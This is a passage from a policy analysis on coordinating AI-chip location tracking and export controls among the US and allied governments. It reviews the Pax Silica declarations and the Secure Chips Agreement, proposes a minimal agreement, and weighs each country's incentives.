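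The controls also left gaps. Japan and the Netherlands restricted goods but did not match the American limits on engineers who service machines already in China. This was one of the complaints behind the MATCH Act. Germany and South Korea, which supply important parts and machines, were not in the group. The Dutch rule at first omitted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, which can also help make advanced chips.

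An agreement on accelerators should take effect on the same date in every member country, as soon after the announcement as engineering allows. Otherwise, a buyer that expected tracking could order untracked chips early, and chips without secure keys might never be able to support location checks.

### Exempting countries that adopt matching controls

In October 2023 the United States tried another approach with the two ASML models, claiming authority over them when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they contained. But BIS included an exception, which it kept in its December 2024 equipment rule. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the claim does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has it on its own control list.

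In September 2024 the Netherlands put both models on its list, and ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences to ship them. The Dutch government regained the decision on its own company's exports, and the United States still got the control it wanted. This arrangement is a conditional exemption, in which a US rule stops applying to an ally that adopts a matching rule.

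#### The licence exception of September 2024

BIS used the idea more widely that month. It began requiring licences to send certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other advanced items to almost any country, and created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries with equivalent controls. BIS publishes a table of the eligible countries for each item. An American company can send a listed quantum computer to Japan without applying for a licence, because Japan controls where that computer can go next.

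Eligibility depends on the item as well as the country, so a country that has matched the US control on quantum computers but not the one on chipmaking tools gets the exception only for quantum computers. The first table included Japan, the UK, Canada and several EU countries for at least some items, but not South Korea, Israel or India. Three months later, South Korea proposed adding 21 items to its own control list, which would have helped it qualify.

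#### The December 2024 equipment rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) claimed broad jurisdiction but exempted many countries. The claim covers certain chipmaking machines from any country if their makers used American technology, software or tools, or if the machines contain a chip made with such tools. Practically every modern machine contains such a chip, so a foreign toolmaker could hardly avoid US jurisdiction by redesigning its product.

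BIS then lifted the licence requirement for machines exported from 33 countries. Of the seven jurisdictions with accelerator designers, the exemption covered Japan, the UK, Canada and all of the EU except Cyprus and Malta, but not South Korea, Israel or India. A Dutch company selling a covered machine to China needed only a Dutch licence, while a Korean competitor selling a similar one needed a licence from BIS.

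BIS apparently based the list on its relations with each government as well as on whether that government had matching controls. Iceland was included although it has no significant chip-equipment industry, while South Korea, which has a large one, was left out. A country that wanted to be added would therefore have had trouble knowing what would qualify it. The exception for ASML's older machines had a clearer test, since anyone could check whether the Dutch list included them.

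#### Why this suits accelerators

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has jurisdiction over almost every advanced accelerator, so an equivalence clause in a US hardware requirement would exempt foreign designers only if their own country had a matching rule. BIS would regulate a Korean designer until Korea adopted such a rule, after which Korea's trade ministry would take over, so Korea would gain nothing for its designers by waiting.

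Governments could also set this up without a treaty, because each would be changing only its own rules. Korea could adopt a requirement one month and the US Commerce Department could recognise it the next.

But an exemption for accelerators would have to depend on which country regulates the designer, wherever the chips were made. Commerce could not copy the existing exemptions, because IEC depends on the country an item is going to and the December 2024 exemption depends on the country it leaves from. An exemption for chips exported from Korea would help Rebellions, whose chips Samsung makes there, but it would miss FuriosaAI's RNGDs, which leave from Taiwan.

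An exemption for accelerators would also have to be narrower than the one in the equipment rule, which frees exempted companies from needing a US licence at all. Commerce could waive the American chip security mechanism while BIS kept the licence requirement for sales to China. Allies that want full control over their exports would find this less attractive than what the Netherlands got for ASML.

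### Pax Silica

An agreement would be easier to start in a group that already meets. The obvious candidate is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026.

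India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of its AI summit in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Finland, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Italy have joined separately. Other signatories include the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. Published lists differ slightly, and Bean also counts Taiwan as part of the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

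Canada is therefore the only one of the seven jurisdictions outside Pax Silica. It attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but doesn't appear among the signatories, and Bean reports criticism of its absence. France, home to VSORA and SiPearl, is covered only by the EU's signature. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

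#### What the signatories have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and contains almost no duties. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "believe". The closest they come to export controls is to support working together to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", and the word "respective" leaves every country with its own policy. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices and to strengthen investment security.

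The declaration does not mention accelerators, location verification or licences. It has no deadlines, no procedure for judging a member and no penalty for doing nothing. South Korea has signed it and can still let Rebellions sell untracked chips to anyone Korean law allows. Tao reports that the Commission confirmed the text is not legally binding.

Ten governments went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were South Korea, Japan, the UK, Israel, India, the United States, Australia, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, citing the Financial Times,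 reported that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did.

The San Francisco declaration defines sensitive technologies as software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. This definition would easily cover accelerators and their design files. But according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, and any specific measure depends on later decisions.

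A related State Department project could be of more practical use. In August the department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying cargo that would start in Panama and give qualifying shipments faster processing. The department could spend up to $50 million on the pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by mid-November. The system would check a shipment's records, so it might catch accelerators on their way to the wrong port, but it would not show where they went after delivery.

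Pax Silica is therefore a useful place to negotiate the agreement but a poor model for it. It includes nearly all the right governments but requires almost nothing of them. A smaller group could use the technology security working group to draft a requirement without waiting for Kazakhstan or Costa Rica to agree.

### Alignment clauses in trade agreements

The United States has won firmer promises on export controls in some trade agreements, where it could offer lower tariffs in return. In October 2025 Cambodia agreed to align with US "unilateral export controls" and to keep its companies from backfilling, or taking over sales that the controls have stopped. Malaysia accepted similar duties on the same day. If the United States made location verification part of its export controls, it could argue that such partners had to adopt it too. They could answer that a duty to build features into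 a chip is not an export control.

None of the seven jurisdictions appears to have accepted language that strong. The EU came closest. In an August 2025 joint statement, it said it planned to "adopt and maintain security requirements in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to destinations of concern. The statement connects this plan to the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The United States would try to make those exports easier "once such requirements are in place".

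That exchange has the right structure for a hardware agreement, because the EU would adopt security requirements in return for easier access to chips. But it concerns American accelerators in European data centres and does not commit the EU to putting mechanisms in VSORA's chips. The phrase "plans to work with" also gives the EU wide discretion. A negotiator could still use the exchange to argue that the EU has accepted the principle of matching American security rules for AI chips.

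The other governments have promised less. In May 2025 the UK and the United States said they intended to cooperate on the "effective use" of export controls, but their document expressly creates no legal obligations. India agreed to cooperate on export controls in a joint statement in February 2026. The technology deals that Japan and South Korea signed with Washington in October 2025 cover technology protection in general terms. Canada and Israel do not seem to have accepted a new clause of this kind.

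| Jurisdiction | In Wassenaar? | On the December 2024 exemption list? | Signed Pax Silica? | Strongest recent promise to the US on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | General cooperation on technology |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | General cooperation on technology |
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperation on export controls |
| EU | All members except Cyprus | 25 of 27 members | Yes | Security requirements "in line with" US ones |
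| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | None apparent |
| Israel | No, but follows the lists | No | Yes | None apparent |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Cooperation on export controls |

South Korea has some of the most advanced chip designers outside the United States, but it was not on the equipment exemption list. It therefore has less experience than the Netherlands or Japan of getting American rules lifted in exchange for adopting its own, and its officials may want firmer assurances before they rely on an exemption.

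### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet safety standards for developing powerful AI. A new international agency would help set those standards and check compliance.

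Members would build up the agreement in four phases:

1. They give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry.
2. Each company that handles the chips becomes responsible for them in turn, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder has to answer for it.
3. Members require security features on the chips themselves.
4. They withhold advanced chips from countries that have not joined the safety regime.

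Belfield places on-chip features in the third phase because companies need time to develop them without making chips slower, more expensive or less secure. The options include location verification, protected areas for sensitive data and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Such limits would make it harder to combine chips into a large cluster. More intrusive features could disable a chip unless its certificate is regularly renewed, or require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts.

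This order suits small designers such as FuriosaAI, which could register its chips and accept audits now, then put secure keys in its next design. But the certificate would amount to a kill switch, which the June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require. Korean buyers who might tolerate a location check would probably object to a feature that let foreign governments turn off their data centres.

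Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC's reports would cover most foreign designers' chips. They would not cover Rebellions, which uses Samsung, so a registry meant to treat designers equally would need Samsung's reports from the start.

#### Do members control all advanced production?

The third phase rests on the assumption that production of the latest AI chips "takes place entirely within" the member countries. If so, nobody could buy a comparable chip without the required features. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the key countries in the supply chain.

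The assumption still holds for the fastest chips, since TSMC makes almost all of them and Huawei's best are far slower.

It fails for chips that are less advanced but still capable enough to matter. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,800, well above the American threshold of 4,800 and the European threshold of 6,000. The Chinese foundry SMIC can make such chips.

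Huawei's shipments are no longer negligible either. Its 3% share of shipments in the last quarter of 2025 came to roughly 135,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1,000 for FuriosaAI's first production batch. Belfield wrote in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away. That was too confident if it meant that outsiders would have nowhere else to buy chips.

For now, Chinese demand probably absorbs most of what Huawei can make, and BIS has warned that using its Ascend chips anywhere may violate US rules. A Gulf company that the members refused to supply would have trouble replacing a large order of Nvidia chips, though it would find it easier to replace a few thousand. The threat of being cut off therefore works best on countries that want very large data centres, and it will weaken if Huawei's exports grow.

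An agreement limited to tracking depends less on this assumption. Its purpose is to show where members' chips have gone, so it could work without denying anyone chips. Members could lose some customers to Huawei, but that would not make a missing Rebel-Quad harder to find.

### A minimal agreement

The agreement below has a common threshold, like the one used by the states that worked around Russia in Wassenaar; a small group of members, as in the equipment alignment; and an incentive modeled on the conditional exemptions. It leaves out AI safety standards, kill switches and a common policy on sales to China because each would give a hesitant government another reason to refuse.

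#### The founding group

The United States, South Korea, Japan and the UK would join first. All four signed both Pax Silica declarations, so their officials already have a forum to meet in. Between them, South Korea, Japan and the UK have authority over Rebellions, FuriosaAI, Preferred Networks and Graphcore, four of the seven designers without an American parent or headquarters.

Taiwan would take part through a parallel arrangement between the unofficial offices that it and the United States use instead of embassies. TSMC would confirm to a designer's home government which covered chips it had made for that designer, so Korea, for example, could compare FuriosaAI's own records with an independent count.

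France, Canada and Israel, home to VSORA, Taalas and NextSilicon respectively, could later join on the same terms. So could India if it gains a designer with chips to export. The EU might join as a whole, but the founding countries should not wait for its 27 licensing authorities to agree.

#### The common performance line

Members would apply the rules to every accelerator designed or marketed for data centres with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more. The US export control entry 3A090.b already uses this number. Unlike the European threshold of 6,000, it would include FuriosaAI's RNGD and Graphcore's Bow IPU. Members would also not need to measure the die.

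A threshold of 4,000 would also cover both chips, but FuriosaAI could get RNGD below it by slowing the chip by just over 2%. It would have to slow the chip by more than 40% to get below 2,400. The data-centre condition would exclude Axelera's Europa and other cards for local use. The United States could keep its own rule for small, dense chips with scores between 1,600 and 2,400.

The members would review the line every year, and three of the four founders could change it. A country that voted against a change could decline to adopt it, but would lose the exemption from US rules for the affected chips. This would prevent any single member from blocking changes, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement, without forcing members to accept duties they had rejected.

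#### The common result

Each member would have to show, within 30 days of a request, where at least 98% of its designers' covered chips are. It could use location verification, surprise inspections or attestations from operators it had vetted. The US Commerce Department would need to accept all three methods for American chips as well, or Nvidia would complain that its rivals faced an easier test.

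A percentage limit on missing chips would, by itself, be too lenient on large companies. If FuriosaAI lost track of 2% of its first 4,000 chips, 80 would be missing, equivalent to about 21 H100s. Nvidia shipped roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and 2% of those would be about 60,000, enough for six clusters of the size that satellites can reliably detect. The agreement should therefore also require the designer's government to investigate when more than a fixed number of chips, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, are missing from any one buyer.

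The duty would apply to sales at home and to chips shipped from other countries. Korea could cover the chips shipped from abroad by attaching conditions to the permits for sending design files to Taiwan.

#### Mutual recognition

Each member would accept another member's finding that a chip met the common result, without asking the designer for a second mechanism or another set of reports. It would also carry out inspections on its own territory at the request of the designer's government and share the findings. A separate annex would specify who holds the keys and location data.

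Under the agreement, one mechanism would satisfy both governments for the Korean designer's sale to Japan, and Japanese inspectors could visit if the chips stopped responding. Korean officials would oversee the sale in Korea. The Emirates would not be a member at first, so the designer would have to write the checks and a right of inspection into its sales contract. The agreement would not permit or forbid the sale to China, which would still need any licences required by US and Korean law.

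#### Exemption from duplicate US rules

Under an equivalence clause, Commerce would accept each member's requirement in place of its own and count chips that met it as covered. BIS would keep its export licences, its Entity List and its power to investigate smuggling.

The exemption would have to be hard to withdraw for political reasons. Commerce could suspend it only if a member missed the common result in two consecutive quarters, and only after 90 days' notice. The suspension would affect only that country's designers.

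#### Legal form and timing

The four governments would sign a political commitment with a detailed technical annex, and each would write the duties into its own law by the same date. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it could take years to ratify, and the annex would be out of date before the treaty took effect.

If the Chip Security Act passes at the end of December 2026, negotiators could work on the annex while Commerce writes its rule during 2027. Korea would need about 12 to 15 months to adopt and apply a general rule of its own. A common starting date in early 2029 would be realistic if Korea waited for the final American rule, and 2028 would be possible if it began drafting earlier.

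#### The clause most likely to fail

The exemption from duplicate US rules is the weakest part of this agreement. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not mention recognising another country's requirement. Commerce could try to grant the exemption through its power to vary the rules by region and company, but a later secretary could just as easily revoke it. Congress also seems unwilling to leave such judgments to the executive, as the deadlines in the MATCH Act show.

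The ASML precedent is only partly useful. American officials could check whether the Dutch control list included the two machines, but with accelerators they would have to trust Korean officials to follow up when chips stopped responding. Members of Congress who already doubt BIS's ability to track American chips may not accept a Korean ministry's assurances about Korean ones.

The best remedy would be to put the exemption and its test into the Act. If Congress refuses, Korea, Japan and the UK could still recognise each other's checks, but their designers would also have to satisfy the US Commerce Department. Korea would then have little reason to adopt a requirement before the United States forced it to.

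## Weighing what each government gains and loses by joining

A government will accept chip tracking if it expects to lose more by staying out than by joining. For most of the seven jurisdictions, accelerators are a small part of that calculation. South Korea's car and memory exports, for example, are worth far more than FuriosaAI's sales, and the country's memory makers need American permission to equip their factories in China.

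None of the seven governments appears to have announced whether it would join a common hardware requirement. Their past decisions give some evidence of their motives, but applying that evidence to tracking takes some guesswork:

| Interest | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and foundries | Washington cut China off from design software for several weeks in 2025 | It would do the same to an ally over missing firmware |
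| Tariffs | Washington offers lower chip tariffs to companies that build factories in the US | It would offer similar relief for tracking |
| Security | The EU, Britain and Japan control exports of fast AI chips | They care enough about diversion to burden their own designers |
| Export income | Graphcore gave up most of its Chinese business because of US controls | Tracking would cost designers sales in other countries |
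| Independence | Governments subsidise domestic accelerators | They would regard tracking as a loss of independence |
| Remote shut-off and surveillance | China accused Nvidia of selling chips with backdoors | Buyers in friendly countries would change supplier to avoid tracking |

### Software, security and independence

Most chip designers depend on software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, or from the US-based design business of Germany's Siemens. In May 2025 the Commerce Department ordered these suppliers to stop selling to China, then withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade truce. A designer that lost this software would struggle to start a new chip, so the threat of a cutoff is serious. But China got the order lifted because it had something to trade, and South Korea also has bargaining power because it supplies memory that American AI companies need.

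Washington has less to offer on foundry capacity, since TSMC sells that to whoever will pay. The U.S. government could instead give a small designer approved status, which would make it easier to send chips to factories in Malaysia.

The security case for tracking is strongest for the largest sellers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. FuriosaAI's first batch was tiny by comparison, so even a Korean official very worried about China's military could reasonably conclude that tracking those chips would change very little.

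Many governments also want computing power that no foreign government controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that China and the United States together have nearly as many regions with GPUs as the rest of the world combined. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards suppliers outside Western rules. The paper is mainly about AI models that anyone can download, but data centre operators who dislike tracking could similarly turn to Huawei.

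### Tariffs as leverage

The United States can threaten its partners with tariffs under two main laws. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act covers imports that threaten national security, and Section 301 of the Trade Act covers unfair foreign practices.

Since 15 January 2026, a narrow group of advanced AI chips has faced a 25% duty under Section 232. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) lists many exemptions, including chips for American data centres, research and start-ups. A foreign designer selling to an American cloud company would therefore not owe the duty. The duty matters more for chips that enter the United States and are then exported, because importers cannot reclaim it. If the Korean designer sent chips through the United States to qualify for a Chinese sale, it might have to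 pay the duty.

The same proclamation threatens broader chip tariffs, depending on how trade negotiations go. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In its trade deal, South Korea got a promise of chip tariff terms no worse than its competitors', which *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) describes as parity rather than exemption. That promise might make it harder for Washington to single out Korean chips over tracking.

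Section 301 tariffs affect many more products. In July the United States imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies, including Japan and South Korea, because those economies had failed to keep out products made with forced labour (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*). In November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had policies that created excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce.

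The US Trade Representative proposed tariffs over excess production, capped at 15% for South Korea, Japan and the EU. India would pay 17% if it completed a trade deal and 25% if talks failed, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The UK, Canada and Israel are not among the 14 targeted economies. The tariffs cannot start before a public hearing on 25 January 2027, and they exclude semiconductors and other goods covered by Section 232, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026).

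None of these tariffs depends on chip tracking. The closest link is BIS's November warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. American negotiators could add tracking to a trade deal, but allies would have reason to doubt that concessions would bring lasting relief. The Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, and the administration has been replacing them under other laws. A country that adopted tracking to avoid one tariff could face another a few months later over forced labour or excess capacity.

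A high tariff on chips would also raise costs for the companies building data centres in the United States. The Commerce Department found that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

### The H20 backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed, citing unnamed American experts, that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator does not seem to have published technical evidence for its claim.

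Its statement also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location capabilities", as translated by TRT World (2025). The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old bill, and no US law required the H20 to report its location. Chinese officials could therefore use a bill that had not passed to raise doubts about a chip already on sale.

The dispute came about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips, but it sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. It blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The backdoor allegation may have contributed, but Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so the lost sales don't show how much buyers feared tracking.

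The Korean designer's main danger is that the accusation spreads to other markets, since BIS would probably block its sale to China anyway. An Emirati buyer might ask whether a chip that reports its location to a server could also receive a command to stop working. The designer could answer that a location check needs no such function, but the buyer would probably want an independent laboratory to confirm that the chip doesn't have one.

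Europeans have had similar worries about American software. In May 2025 news outlets reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Accelerators are harder to replace than office software, but the case shows that a European institution will sometimes change supplier because it fears an American cut-off.

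### Whether tracking wins or loses customers

A designer could advertise its chips as free of foreign tracking. Nvidia came close to this in August 2025 when it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in response to the Chinese allegations. The company compared a remote kill switch to a car dealer keeping a control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws.

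The comparison applies better to a kill switch than to a location check, because a location check does not need access to the customer's data or control over the chip. Nvidia made a similar distinction when it defended optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

By late 2026 Nvidia had decided to require foreign AI cloud specialists to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which had previously been optional for everyone. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

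Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried about their effect on honest customers. But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped those customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

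In 2024, the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and follow security rules backed by the American and Emirati governments as part of a partnership with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42. The agreement did not require location checks in each chip, but it suggests that a Gulf company will accept American oversight in return for American technology.

Cloud companies have complained more about losing Chinese customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and that one response was that this would "definitely hurt business". That complaint is about whom the providers may serve, so it is weak evidence of how they feel about location checks.

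This evidence favours trusted status, but most of it comes from companies that badly want Nvidia's chips. Customers might not accept the same terms from a smaller supplier such as FuriosaAI. But no allied designer seems to have built a sales campaign around untracked chips, perhaps because few buyers have yet had to choose between tracked and untracked ones.

### Five allied jurisdictions

#### South Korea

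South Korea supports domestic accelerators more deliberately than most of the others. In 2023 it planned to spend about 826 billion won, roughly $600 million, on AI chips by 2030. A newer state-backed fund of 150 trillion won for strategic industries has invested in Rebellions. Korean telecoms companies and LG are the main buyers of the country's accelerators, but its chip designers also want customers in the Gulf, and an investment arm of Saudi Aramco bought a stake in Rebellions in 2024.

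Yet South Korea depends on American chips. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and leading companies, 65 times the size of FuriosaAI's first batch of chips. Losing access to Nvidia's next generation would do more immediate damage to Korean AI than a location-verification requirement for Korean designers.

South Korea's position on China is the most awkward of the seven. China bought about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and both large South Korean memory makers have factories there. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, scrapped a $45 billion plan for two memory plants in New York after SK Hynix struggled to get US approval for equipment at its Chinese factory. The company had hoped that sales from the expanded Chinese factory would help pay for the New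 York plants.

In November, Korea's trade ministry rejected the US finding of excess capacity. USTR had cited a planned Korean chip cluster as evidence. The ministry promised to defend the 15% tariff ceiling and keep its main industrial policies, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). Korean officials could see a requirement to track chips as another American attempt to hold back an industry they are trying to build.

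The most persuasive offer to Seoul would probably combine an equivalence clause with multi-year licences to maintain the existing factories in China. Washington could grant maintenance licences more easily than permission to expand, because expansion would undermine its own controls. Seoul would also want the offer in writing.

#### Japan

Japan plans to spend more than ¥10 trillion on chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Much of that is for Rapidus, a new foundry intended to compete with TSMC. Preferred Networks uses many of the accelerators it designs, and the next national supercomputer will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs. A tracking duty would therefore affect one small domestic supplier and leave most Japanese AI projects unchanged.

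Japan's toolmakers have a lot at stake in China. Tokyo Electron earned about two-fifths of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. Japan has a strong security reason to cooperate with Washington, but it has seen how quickly Beijing can retaliate.

Joining would place little burden on Japan's designers, so Japan might agree to join in return for recognition of METI's checks and a promise that Korean designers would face the same duty. It would probably also ask for a promise of help in case China responded by cutting off important materials. These conditions are inferences, because Japan has said little publicly about the current US bills.

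#### The UK

Britain has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic AI companies, and has also offered to buy British AI hardware early. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia processors. Fractile and Olix have no chips to sell yet, so tracking would take up their engineers' time before it could lose them any customers.

Graphcore has already lost business to US controls. In November 2023 it stopped most of its sales in China and blamed US export rules. Its Japanese owner, SoftBank, is working with the Emirati investment fund MGX on Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States. SoftBank has more to gain from good relations with Washington than from selling untracked Graphcore chips.

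Britain has also found that technology agreements offer limited protection in trade disputes. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, which the United States suspended three months later over trade disagreements. Britain might join in return for firmer technology cooperation and a role for its AI Security Institute in testing the mechanisms. The institute already tests advanced AI models, so the United States would give up little by making this offer.

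#### The EU

The EU wants to mobilise €20 billion for AI gigafactories and is supporting a €240 million project to develop European processors and accelerators. European public buyers still rely on American chips for their largest machines. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, uses about 24,000 Nvidia processors.

The EU's exposure to China lies mainly in chipmaking equipment, so its recent complaints about US controls have mostly concerned US claims of authority over ASML's sales. Since the EU has said it plans to match US security requirements for AI chips, it might accept location tracking if European authorities ran the checks and kept the records.

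The United States could more realistically offer Europe access to American accelerators on predictable terms than an exemption from the MATCH Act in return for Europe's own equipment controls. The exemption would be the most valuable concession, but Congress cares much more about ASML's sales to China than about VSORA's future exports, so it would be giving up far more than it gained.

#### Canada

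Canada has committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years, mainly to give researchers and companies access to powerful computers. Its chip designers are vulnerable. Untether AI, a Toronto accelerator company, closed in June 2025, and AMD hired many of its engineers. Canada still has Taalas, whose specialised chip would be a low priority for tracking, and Tenstorrent's remaining engineers in Toronto.

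About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, which gives Washington more leverage over Canada than over any of the other six. In January 2026 Canada agreed to lower tariffs on some Chinese electric cars in return for better access for its farm products, and Trump threatened Canada with a 100% tariff. After that, a tracking requirement might seem like a small concession to Canadian trade officials, but voters might see it as giving in to pressure.

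If Canada were invited to join Pax Silica and help write the technical standard, its government could present the duty as a shared decision. More predictable trade terms would be worth far more to Canada, if the United States were willing to offer them.

### Israel

Israel relies on the United States for military aid worth $3.8 billion a year under an agreement that runs to 2028, although the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. It has also given up technology sales to China at American insistence, including a contract for Phalcon radar aircraft that it cancelled in 2000. It tightened its defence export controls after another dispute in 2005, over attack drones it had sold to China.

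Israel's government helps pay for chip research, but it also supported a national supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia employs about 5,000 people in Israel, and Intel owns the Israeli chip designer Habana. These American companies would have to follow a US hardware requirement whatever the Israeli government decided. NextSilicon is the main designer whose treatment is in doubt, and it already sells to a US national laboratory.

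Washington could make a fairly small concession by having BIS let Israeli companies such as NextSilicon become authorized designers, as Korean and Indian companies can. Israel could then add fast accelerators to its export list and require checks on them. Israel might also agree in order to sell to the Gulf, since Emirati buyers that want American approval may prefer chips that already meet US rules.

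### India

India wants to stay free to deal with rival powers, including Russia. It belongs to Pax Silica but has no defence alliance with the United States. In 2024, trade records showed an Indian drug company sending Russia more than 1,000 servers fitted with high-end American AI chips. A location check could help detect similar shipments, but the Indian government may not want to report its companies' trade with Russia to the United States.

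India's national AI programme has a budget of about ₹104 billion, roughly $1.2 billion, and has made more than 38,000 accelerators available at subsidised prices, nearly all of them American designs. India has no accelerator of its own to export, so it would lose almost nothing by placing legal obligations on its chip designers. Its cooperation would matter mostly for inspecting Indian data centres and issuing permits for chips leaving the country.

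The proposed tariffs are one possible incentive. The difference between 17% and 25% would add $800 million a year in duties on every $10 billion of affected exports. Secure supplies of American accelerators would help too. But India might reject an agreement that required it to follow US policy on Russia, so negotiators would do better to ask only for checks on chips that leave its approved data centres.

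### A simple decision model

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose joining costs South Korea $10 million in compliance and $40 million in lost sales. Staying out creates some chance that it will lose $400 million of trade, and joining removes that risk completely. Joining then pays if:

chance of losing the trade × $400 million > $10 million + $40 million

South Korea should join if the chance of losing the trade by staying out is above 12.5%, which is the $50 million cost of joining divided by the $400 million loss. If Korean officials think the chance is 20%, the expected loss from staying out is $80 million, so joining saves $30 million on average. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is only $20 million, so South Korea should stay out.

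The threshold changes if other governments share the costs or make the same commitment:

| Change | Compliance cost | Lost sales | Chance at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | $40 million | Above 12.5% |
| The United States pays for compliance | None | $40 million | Above 10% |
| Designers share one technical standard and location service | $4 million | $40 million | Above 11% |
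| Rivals join and buyers have few untracked alternatives | $10 million | $10 million | Above 5% |

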